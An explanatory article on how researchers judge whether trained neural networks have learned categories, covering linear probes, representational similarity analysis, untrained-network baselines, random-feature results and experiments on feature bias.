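# Which categories trained neural networks recover, compared with the structure present before training

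## What does it mean for a network to recover a category?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output in a series of steps, called layers. For example, a network might label photographs "animal" or "tool". It receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, three for every pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). The first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results form a new list of numbers. The second layer does the same to that list with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces one score for "animal" and one for "tool". The list that a layer produces for a photograph is that layer's *representation* of the photograph.

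An *untrained network* has random weights, and its answers are about as good as coin flips. During training, a program feeds in photographs with known labels, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network labels most new photographs correctly. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the input is text and the task is usually to predict the next word, so nobody supplies a list of which words are nouns.

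A *category* is a grouping of inputs, such as "animal" or "past-tense verb". A *feature* is a property that varies from input to input, such as colour or grammatical number, and its values define categories ("red", "plural"). If a trained network's representations of animals differ systematically from those of tools, the difference may not come entirely from training, because photographs of animals and tools already differ. If the animals mostly stand on grass and the tools mostly lie on workbenches, average colour alone will distinguish many of them, and a network with random weights will preserve much of that difference. Finding out what training did therefore requires a clear definition of "recovering" a category and a check on how much of the category could be recovered before training.

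### Three senses of "recover"

Researchers use "recover", "represent" and "encode" for claims of very different strength. Baker, Lange and colleagues trace this ambiguity through neuroscience, computer science and philosophy in *Use and usability* (2026). In the loosest usage they describe, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The three senses below all require more than carrying information.

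A category is *decodable* if someone who sees only the representation can predict it better than chance. The usual way to test this is now the *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, so that probing does not change it, and records its representation h of each photograph in a set. The researcher then fits a simple classifier by searching for a list of weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for animals and negative for tools. With more than two categories, the probe computes one such score for each and converts the scores to probabilities. The result is the probe's accuracy on photographs that were not used to fit it.

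One reason to use a linear probe is that a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the category itself, so its success would reveal little about the representation. Another argument is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums, so the next layer could use whatever a weighted sum can pick out. However, a linear probe can miss a category that is present. Suppose a photograph shows an animal exactly when one of two numbers in the representation is 1 and the other is 0. No single weighted sum separates the animals from the rest, though a tiny two-layer network does so perfectly. A low score on a linear probe therefore does not show that the category is absent, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

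A category can also organise the *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances between the representations of different inputs. By this criterion, a network has recovered "animal" if its representations of animals are closer to one another than to those of tools. This is a stricter test than probing, because a probe can succeed if the two groups separate along a single direction, even if thousands of other directions vary with lighting, background or pose.

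Finally, the network may *use* the category to produce its output. Evidence for this has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the part of the representation that carries the category, runs the remaining layers as usual, and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

The first can hold without the other two. Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, and its last representation has just two numbers.

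| Photograph | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9 | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | 1 |
| Hammer on a kitchen table | 1 | 0 |
| Spade in a flower bed | 9 | 0 |

The network outputs "outdoors" when the first number exceeds 5 and gives the second number no weight. A probe for "animal" can check whether the second number exceeds 0.5 and be right every time. But the representation groups the photographs by setting, so each animal is next to a tool. The dog is at distance 1 from the spade and distance 8 from the cat, and the cat's nearest neighbour is the hammer. The network also doesn't use the category, since changing the second number from 1 to 0 leaves every output unchanged. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives the general result as a proposition that a readout can recover a property from a representation even though setting that property to any value makes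 no difference to what the classifier outputs.

If we multiply the second number by 20, the dog is still 8 away from the cat but is now 20 away from the spade. Distance now separates the animals from the tools, but the network still doesn't use the category. If we instead kept the original numbers and changed only the output rule, so that it depended on the second number, the network would use a category that hardly shows in its distances.

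### Comparing two networks by their distances

Two networks rarely have matching neurons, and often have different numbers of them, so researchers can't compare their representations entry by entry. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares distances within each network instead. The researcher picks a set of inputs, computes the distance between each network's representations of every pair, and records each network's distances in a table. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between their tables. Such a table shows "what distinctions between stimuli are emphasized" (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). The method comes from neuroscience. In an influential early application, which *Representational maps in the brain* recounts, Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared how the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved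 in recognising objects, responded to pictures of animate and inanimate objects in people and in monkeys.

The four photographs shown to the made-up network and its altered version make six pairs. The original distances are about 8 for dog–cat, 8.1 for dog–hammer, 1 for dog–spade, 1 for cat–hammer, 8.1 for cat–spade and 8 for hammer–spade. After the multiplication they are, in the same order, 8, 21.5, 20, 20, 21.5 and 8. A probe for "animal" scores 100% on both networks. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.4 using the distances themselves (Pearson's correlation) and +0.5 using their ranks (Spearman's). Six distances are far too few to support any conclusion, but the disagreement is a reason for caution because both correlations are in use, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) notes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting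 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores can be well above zero by chance for unrelated representations. They argue that a score can't be interpreted without knowing what it would be after shuffling which input goes with which.

### Training cannot add information about the input

It is tempting to picture training as a process that puts more information about animals into the representation of a photograph. That cannot happen. Let C be the category, x the photograph and h its representation. The *mutual information* I(C; x) measures how much, on average, seeing x reduces one's uncertainty about C. With equal numbers of animals and tools there is one bit of uncertainty to remove, and no more. The *data-processing inequality* states that

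I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x).

The photograph x determines the representation h, so h adds no information about C once x is known, and I(C; x, h) = I(C; x). The chain rule also gives I(C; x, h) = I(C; h) + I(C; x | h), where the last term is the information about C that x adds once h is known. That term cannot be negative, so I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x).

The argument doesn't depend on how the weights were set, so it applies to trained and untrained networks alike, and again from each layer to the next. Training stores a way of telling animals from tools in the weights, but once the weights are fixed, the photograph is the only source of information about what it shows. The loosest sense of "represent" therefore doesn't help in finding out what a network has learned, because by that standard the raw pixels represent every category at least as well as any layer does.

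A network can change how easily the category can be read out and how much of the geometry it takes up. Alain and Bengio illustrate the first with a photograph of a lion, shown either as a picture or as a printed page of computer code. A person in danger can use only the picture. They also fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% in the last block of layers. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains how this fits with the inequality. A linear probe in effect estimates the information in a layer, and its estimate can rise from layer to layer while the true amount falls, because the remaining information becomes easier for the probe to pick up.

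Some of the fall in error across ResNet-50, though, presumably comes from later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left the probe at the input with three numbers per photograph (the average red, green and blue) and the probe at the end with 2,048. Depth can also reduce error without any learning. When they fitted probes to a small untrained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the random layers brought the error down from 8% to 2%.

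### What to compare with

By itself, a high probe score on a trained network shows "that a concept is present, but not that training put it there" (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026, *PhysSAE*). To check whether training did, researchers compare the score with a *baseline*, the same measurement on something that has not learned. They commonly use four baselines, which answer different questions.

| Baseline | What the researcher measures | Question it answers |
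|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | The same probe, or the same distances, on the pixels | How readable was the category before any network processed the data? |
| Untrained network | The same architecture with its initial random weights | How readable does this architecture make the category without learning? |
| Re-randomised network | The trained network with random weights of the same mean and variance in place of its own | Does the result depend on the particular weights, or only on their overall size? |
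| Shuffled labels | A probe on the trained network, with random labels in place of the true ones | How much of the score could the probe achieve by itself? |

The difference between an untrained and a re-randomised network matters because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern, and size affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore drew new random weights for each part of a language model, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights in that part. One version replaced all the weights. The other kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers before the first layer. Comparing the two versions shows how much of a result depends on that table.

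A probe with many adjustable weights may also simply memorise which inputs belong to which category. Shuffled labels can detect this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model could not have learned these labels in training, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe. Subtracting this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task gives the probe's *selectivity*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, presents as a standard check. Selectivity does not show where the structure came from, because an untrained network can also pass the check if the inputs already separate the category.

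Shuffling can also be too easy a test to pass. Patil and colleagues studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, whose quantities of interest vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values across points destroys this smoothness, and every quantity they tried easily beat its shuffled version. They instead used untrained networks and networks trained on *other* equations as comparisons. The latter help distinguish what a network learns from its own task and what it would learn from any similar task.

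### The same 85% twice

Suppose a researcher tests two categories on one trained network, using 1,000 new photographs for each, split evenly between the two answers. A probe for "animal or tool" and a probe for "edible or inedible" both get 85% right. Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, the two probes do equally well.

Then the researcher fits the same probes to the network as it was before training. They score 50% on "edible or inedible" and 80% on "animal or tool". For the first category, training cut the probe's mistakes from 500 to 150 and produced all of its accuracy above chance. For the second, training cut the mistakes from 200 to 150, and 30 of the trained network's 35 percentage points above chance were already there before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that a guessing baseline doesn't separate the structure a model computes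 from the structure already in its input.

A gain of 5 points is probably real if it was measured on 1,000 photographs, where the sampling error of such a difference is roughly 1.7 points. On 100 photographs the error would be over 5 points, and the gain could easily be luck. The untrained network's score also depends on its random initial weights, and another set might have given 77% or 84%. It is therefore safer to try several untrained networks, though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the number need not be large. If the researcher tries 20 and none of them reaches 85%, the chance of a trained network standing out that far by accident is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

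The choice of baseline can also change the answer. If a probe on the raw pixels tells animals from tools 83% of the time, then the random layers made the category slightly harder to read, and the trained network is only 2 points better than no network at all. Both comparisons are valid. Comparing with the untrained network isolates the effect of learning, while the pixel baseline shows whether the category is easier to read from the trained network than from its input.

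All of these figures measure decodability, which can improve only slightly even when the geometry changes a lot. In the four-photograph network, the probe scored 100% both before and after the second number grew twentyfold and the dog's nearest neighbour changed from a spade to a cat.

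## How much category structure exists before training?

In the made-up example above, a probe on the untrained network could already tell animals from tools 80% of the time. Probes on real untrained networks can also score well above chance. Random weights transform every photograph in the same way, so photographs that start out similar end up similar. Random layers also compute many arbitrary combinations of their inputs, and a probe can use the ones that happen to correlate with a category. In image networks, the architecture also favours some distinctions over others, whatever the weights are.

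### Random layers keep similar inputs similar

Think of each photograph as an arrow whose coordinates are its pixel values. The *cosine similarity* of two photographs is the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Now pass both photographs through a layer that takes weighted sums with random weights, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and replaces negative sums with zero (an operation called *ReLU*). Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to the angle when the layer has infinitely many units. The cosine similarity of the two outputs is

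k(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Their full formula also contains the lengths of the two inputs, but these cancel in the cosine, which *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) calls the normalised kernel. (A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs.)

For two photographs at right angles, θ = π/2, so sin θ = 1, cos θ = 0 and k = 1/π, or 0.318. For two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.5, θ = π/3, and k = (0.866 + 1.047)/π = 0.609. For a second random layer, we convert these new cosines back into angles and apply the formula again.

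| Random layers | Pair at right angles | More similar pair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (input) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.609 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.684 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Both numbers rise because ReLU outputs are never negative. Even two inputs at right angles both activate a quarter of the units, and no negative products offset this overlap. But the more similar pair always remains more similar. As the cosine between two inputs increases, the cosine between their outputs increases at the rate 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. This rate is between 0 and 1 whenever θ is strictly between 0 and π, so the order of similarities never changes and the gaps between them always shrink.

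If images of animals are closer to one another than to images of tools in pixel space, then, they remain so after any number of these random layers. But if a photo of a dog on a lawn starts out closer to a photo of a spade in a flower bed than to one of a cat on a sofa, it stays closer to the spade at any depth. The rank correlation between cosine similarities in pixel space and in this idealised network is therefore 1 at every depth, even though the network has learned nothing.

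A real layer has finitely many units, so its similarities scatter around the formula's values. The scatter is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. It matters more in deeper layers because the gap is smaller there. An error of 0.02 is harmless when the gap is 0.29 but not when it is 0.03.

### Random units make new distinctions readable

A linear probe can do better on random layers than on the raw input, even if those layers preserve the order of similarities, because the probe depends on more than that order. An example is the *XOR* problem (for "exclusive or"), the case mentioned earlier in which a photograph shows an animal exactly when one of two numbers is 1 and the other is 0.

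To classify all four cases correctly, a linear probe needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b with w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the animals, and b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for the rest. The first two conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but the last two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no linear probe can satisfy all four. It can classify at most three cases correctly, for example by answering "animal" whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5. The classifier can also be given the output of one ReLU unit, u = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as an input.

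| x₁ | x₂ | Animal? | u | x₁ + x₂ − 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum, and a threshold of 0.5 gets every case right.

That unit was hand-picked, but units of the form relu(ax₁ + bx₂) can also work when a and b are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. When a and b have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the unit makes XOR solvable in the same way. When they have the same sign, the unit is either zero on all four cases or a plain weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, so it adds nothing. With ten random units, the chance that none of them helps is 1 in 1,024, so using more units can substitute for learning, at least on a problem this small.

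Wieting and Kiela's *No Training Required* (2019) traces the general principle to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover. A linear classifier is more likely to be able to separate points after they are mapped nonlinearly into a space with many dimensions, provided the points do not crowd the space. This applies to arbitrary groupings as much as to sensible ones, so random units also make it easier for a probe to memorise its training labels. Random units help the probe classify new photographs only if the category depends on the input in a reasonably regular way.

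Using Cho and Saul's kernel amounts to fitting a classifier on top of infinitely many random units. They tested it on deciding whether a rectangle in a small greyscale image was wider than it was tall, and whether a white region was convex. Across the versions they tried, the error was 22.4% to 25.6% on the rectangles and 17.2% to 20.5% on the convex regions. The best earlier error rates from deep belief networks, a type of trained multilayer network, were 22.5% and 18.6%.

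### What convolution and pooling add

In the layers considered so far, every unit receives every pixel. Image networks mostly use *convolutional* layers, in which each unit receives only a small patch and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. A *pooling* step then keeps the largest (or the average) response in each neighbourhood. Unlike a wide, fully connected random layer, convolution followed by pooling can change which inputs are most alike.

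Random filters can change which images are most similar before any training. For example, the four-pixel images A = (0, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 0) show the same bright dot in different places. They share no bright pixel, so their cosine similarity is 0, while A and C = (0, 1, 1, 0) share one and have a similarity of 0.71. An untrained network can apply a filter with random weights a and b to each pair of neighbouring pixels, then apply ReLU and keep the largest response. Before ReLU, the filter gives b, a and 0 for A, and 0, b and a for B, so their largest responses are always equal. C also produces a + b, which is larger than either weight alone when both are positive. Over many random filters, A and B have identical lists of largest responses and C's list differs, so A's nearest neighbour is now B instead of C.

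The architecture of a convolutional network builds in the assumption that moving an object does not make it a different object, so even a network with random weights has some tolerance to movement. Real networks usually pool over small neighbourhoods, which means this tolerance builds up over several layers and is rarely as complete as in this example.

### Classifiers on random image features

Researchers have long known that convolutional networks with random weights do well in computer vision. Wieting and Kiela cite Jarrett and colleagues (2009) and Saxe and colleagues (2011). In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) compared many architectures. They reduced each network's output to a single number and redrew its random weights thousands of times. Each draw gives one number per photograph, so 3,072 draws give as many numbers as there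 are pixel values in a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They fitted one linear classifier to these numbers and another to the pixels, so length did not affect the comparison. They call the similarity obtained by averaging over infinitely many draws the *Neural Network Prior Kernel*.

The random features from every architecture did better than the pixels. As a control, Amid and colleagues tried random weighted sums with no nonlinear step. These did about as well as the pixels, and adding more of them did not improve the result. The gain therefore came from the nonlinear units, as in the XOR example. A small network with two convolutional layers did best. Making a fully connected network deeper did not help, which is consistent with the gaps shrinking from layer to layer.

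On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and so a chance accuracy of 0.1%, a linear classifier on about 150,000 pixel values got 3.4% of the test photographs right. With 4,096 random features from untrained ResNet-18 networks it got 10.3%, and with 31,568 features 12.2%. By comparison, Alain and Bengio's probes on the last block of a trained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, were right about 69% of the time. Amid and colleagues took each random feature from a separate network, so their results describe an architecture's average over random weights. A single untrained network might do better or worse.

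They also compared the classifiers' weights for each class to see which classes were similar. The classes closest to "horse" were the same for the random features as for a trained ResNet-18. For "automobile", the results for the random features were closer to those for the pixels. Amid and colleagues conjecture that training starts from the random representation and enhances it. The similarities fit that idea, but the classifiers were trained with the labels, so some of the agreement may reflect the labels and the photographs more than the random networks.

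### Single units that respond to faces

Other researchers have looked for categories in individual units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested AlexNet with random weights. AlexNet is an image classifier that neuroscientists also use as a model of the visual cortex. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (P < 0.001). In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units were face-selective.

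That is only 0.6% of the units, but it is too many to be due to chance. If faces had no special effect on any unit, about 43 units would pass a two-sided test at this threshold, and only half of those would respond more to faces than to other things. Baek and colleagues also found that the units responded more strongly to new faces from other collections and to computer-generated faces. Scrambling the faces reduced the response to the level for other objects, so the arrangement of the parts mattered. A classifier that used only 465 face-selective units detected faces about as well as one that used the whole layer.

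Selective units are probably easier to find for faces than for most categories in an untrained network. When Baek and colleagues repeated the search with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images clustered more tightly in the untrained layer tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59), and the images that best activated those units tended to have a simple layout. A probe that combines many units might still detect the other 961 classes.

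The effect of training on the face units depended on the training images. After training on ImageNet with added face images, the network had fewer face-selective units than before, but they were more selective, and face detection improved. After training on 500 classes with no recognisable faces, selectivity and detection fell below the untrained level. Selectivity also fell after training on the original ImageNet, which contains faces but has no "face" label.

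### The dispute over number units

Claims about units selective for number have held up less well. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2019 that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network responded selectively to the number of dots in an image. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) recount in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* that Kim and colleagues (2021) found similar units in networks with random weights and concluded that training on objects was not needed to produce them.

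Nasr and colleagues used seven images for each combination of 16 numbers between 1 and 30 and three image styles, for a total of 336. The styles varied or controlled the dots' size, density and shape. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its response (p < 0.01) but style and the interaction between style and number did not. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained network. When they used more images, the share in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly to a negligible level.

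Zhang and Wu's explanation is that there were too few images compared with the number of units. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if number made no difference to any unit, only about 1% would pass the first part of the test by chance, however many units there were. The other part of the test is a more likely cause. A unit passes it when the researcher finds no effect of style, and a moderate effect of dot size or density is easy to miss with seven images per combination but not with 80. On this reading, the untrained units respond to something that varies with number, such as the amount of white in the image, rather than to number itself. However, when Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to report the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination.

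Later experiments with more realistic images support this reading. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) used photorealistic scenes with varied objects and backgrounds. Networks trained to recognise objects carried information about number in their overall pattern of activity. Activity in untrained networks did not distinguish the numbers, and seemed to reflect simple visual statistics of the scene.

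Counting selective units may be a poor way to find out what a network represents. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested trained networks with 16,000 images of everyday objects. In a network trained to classify number, only 0.05% of the units were selective for number, yet the network performed far better than chance and generalized to unfamiliar objects with some loss of accuracy. In a network trained only on objects, 0.39% of the units were selective for number, but number was hard to decode from the network.

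Learning to classify numbers does not seem to build on the early number-selective units either. Mistry and colleagues took a network trained on objects and taught it to classify displays of 1 to 9 dots. In its last layer, only 2.9% of the original number-selective units kept their preferred number, and removing these units did not reduce the network's accuracy.

### Where random image features run out

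Random layers do worst when members of a category look different from one another and resemble members of other categories. For example, photographs of two people from the front can have more pixels in common than photographs of one person from the front and the side. *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how networks recognise faces and their expressions, fitted a classifier to an untrained network's representations of faces from two angles and tested it on a third. The classifier identified the expression correctly about 16% of the time, which is close to chance, and the person 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the layer. Baek and colleagues did find untrained units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects from any angle, so telling a face from a chair across viewpoints is evidently much easier than telling whose face it is.

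In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (Barak and Loewenstein, 2024), random convolutional layers supplied usable features, but later layers had to learn which of them mattered. The networks were given puzzles in which the colour, size or number of shapes changed steadily over five images, and had to choose the next image from four. Each network started with random weights and adjusted them in ten small steps, using only the puzzle it was solving. The networks chose correctly 58% of the time, and 57% of the time with the convolutional layers frozen at their random weights. Freezing the whole encoder, the part that turns an image into a number, reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

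### Words start without any resemblance

Language models start with much less category structure than image models do. Two photographs of dogs have pixels in common, but "dog" and "cat" are separate vocabulary entries, and an untrained transformer (the type of network behind current language models) gives each entry its own random list of numbers. With 768 numbers per entry, the cosine similarity of two entries is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "hammer". Random layers preserve the order of similarities, but the order among these entries is random.

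A probe on an untrained network can still score close to 100% on "animal or tool" if the same words appear in the probe's training and test sentences. The random layers keep different words distinct, so the probe only has to memorise which words are animals. Its accuracy should fall to 50% on new animal and tool words. Accuracy on new words may be a little higher for grammatical categories, because models often split rarer words into fragments, and many past-tense verbs then share the fragment "ed".

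Wieting and Kiela tested how well sentences can be classified when trained word embeddings are combined using only random weights. They started with existing 300-number word embeddings, trained on large amounts of text, and turned each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers in three ways. The first method multiplied each word's embedding by random weights and pooled the results. The other two used recurrent networks with random weights, which process the words in order and update a list of numbers after each word. One of these, the *echo state network*, lets the influence of earlier words fade gradually. Wieting and Kiela then fitted linear classifiers to the resulting lists for ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same.

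InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled pairs of sentences, beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word embeddings and might have done better with newer ones. Wieting and Kiela also used probes to test for particular properties of the sentences, where the differences were more informative. The table gives the percentage correct.

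| Property | Pooled embeddings | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject singular or plural | 78.0 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 50.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
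| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |

Tense and number can mostly be read from the words themselves, so the embeddings provide most of the score and the trained encoders add a few points. Pooling gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same list, so a probe on pooled embeddings can detect swapped words only at chance. A random recurrent network retains some of the order, and the echo state network beat InferSent at detecting swapped neighbours, but SkipThought was clearly ahead of both. Detecting a replaced noun or verb requires some information about which words belong together. No random encoder beat chance on this task, and the trained encoders did only slightly better. On the simplest property, which word a sentence contains, the random projection beat both trained encoders, and SkipThought scored nearly 8 points below the pooled embeddings.

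## Which distinctions does training strengthen, weaken or add?

In ordinary photographs, colour, shape and background correlate with the label to an unknown degree, so it is hard to tell which of them a network has learned. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by generating images in which they set exactly how strongly each feature correlated with the label.

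### Learning one feature and ignoring the others

Hermann and Lampinen used two collections of images. The first consists of *Navon* figures, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. In each figure, small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter, such as an H made of small Ts. Hermann and Lampinen call the large letter the shape and the small letter the texture. The second collection, *Trifeature*, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Every combination is equally common, so an object's shape can't be predicted from its colour.

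Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of these features, the target. A network learning colours had to name the colours of some shapes and textures that were absent from its training, so it could not succeed by memorising whole objects. They fitted linear probes for every feature to the upper layers of each network, before and after training.

Before training, a probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. On the Navon figures, probes on the same layer identified the large and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing among the 23 letters. ResNet-50 scored about 25% on these figures. In AlexNet, accuracy fell through the later fully connected layers, which fits the way gaps between similarities shrink through random layers. The fully connected layers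 were also narrow, with 29 or 95 units, so the probes had fewer inputs.

Training made the target easier to decode wherever there was room for improvement. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance, so comparing the trained network only with chance would have missed this loss.

### Two features that predict the same label

Features of real objects often go together, as the colour and shape of a banana do. Hermann and Lampinen imitated this by pairing each shape with a colour, so that, for example, every triangle was red. A network could then get every label right by using the colour, the shape or both. They used probes to test the network on images in which shape and colour were no longer paired.

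When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet. Shape was considerably less decodable, and was harder to decode from two of the three layers than before training. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, shape was easier to decode, and texture was harder to decode from the last convolutional layer than before training. In ResNet-50, colour was also easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In each case, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode before it.

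Other experiments used weaker pairings, in which only some of the triangles were red and the target alone predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, decoding accuracy for the paired feature mostly stayed at or below its untrained level and changed little as the pairing grew stronger, until nine images in ten matched. At that point it rose slightly above the untrained level.

In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network would give up accuracy to use an easier feature. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which can be detected with a single weighted sum, and the other 16 contained a hard cue, the XOR of two numbers. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue matched it. They measured how much the network relied on each cue by testing it on data where the other cue was useless.

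Suppose the hard cue matches the label 90% of the time and the easy cue 80%. The cues disagree when only the hard one is right (probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or only the easy one is (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The hard cue is therefore right in 69% of disagreements, so the best rule is to always follow it. The network relied more on the easy cue. It had only 256 training examples, which may have made the XOR harder to find, but it did learn to use the hard cue when the easy one predicted the label poorly.

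When the network relied on the easy cue, the hard cue, an XOR, was difficult to decode from its last hidden layer. Probes with their own hidden layer, fitted to 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than linear probes, so the network probably did not keep the XOR in a form that a linear probe would miss. A probe could still recover one of the 32 input numbers about 80% of the time, even when the cue it belonged to was useless.

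Here, too, probing the untrained network gave a hint of what would happen. The probe could decode the easy cue about 75% of the time, but could not decode the hard one. In a run where the easy cue matched the label only 65% of the time, the network learned that cue first. As it learned the hard cue, it relied less on the easy one, which also became less decodable, though neither measure fell to chance. Training can therefore strengthen a distinction early and weaken it later, so the result may depend on when the researcher measures it.

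### Why trained networks still resemble untrained ones

Hermann and Lampinen also used representational similarity analysis to compare networks trained on different Trifeature tasks. Networks trained on the same task were the most similar. But a network trained on one task resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on another task.

It would be easy to conclude that training had changed little, but the result doesn't require that. Imagine an untrained network in which a difference in colour and a difference in shape each add 1 to the squared distance between two images. Training on colour raises colour's contribution to 3, and training on shape raises shape's to 3. If colour differences and shape differences are equally common and independent, the correlation between the squared distances of two networks with contributions (a, b) and (c, d) is

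(ac + bd) / (√(a² + b²) √(c² + d²)).

The cosine similarity between the colour-trained network (3, 1) and the untrained network (1, 1) is 4/√20, or 0.89. The similarity between the colour-trained network and the shape-trained network (1, 3) is 6/10, or 0.6. The untrained network lies between the two trained ones because training changed them in different directions, and this would be true even if both had changed a great deal.

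The similarity scores also varied with the feature the networks were trained on. Two networks trained on shape had a correlation of 0.62, about the same as two untrained networks, but two trained on texture had a correlation of 0.41. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned different categories, since both texture-trained networks had learned to name the same textures.

### Learned equally well, represented unequally

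In these experiments, features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output and training until the network reported all of them accurately on new inputs. They then measured how much of the variation in the representations each feature explained. To do so, they predicted every representation h from the value of the feature alone and computed

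R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (average squared distance of h from its mean).

In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input number and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained network computed both features correctly on all new inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which revisits the experiment for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer (an R² above 0.5), while the hard one explained about 5%. Each feature splits the inputs in half, so the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared distance between the average activations of its two groups. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the averages were about three times as far apart for the easy feature (√10 ≈ 3.2).

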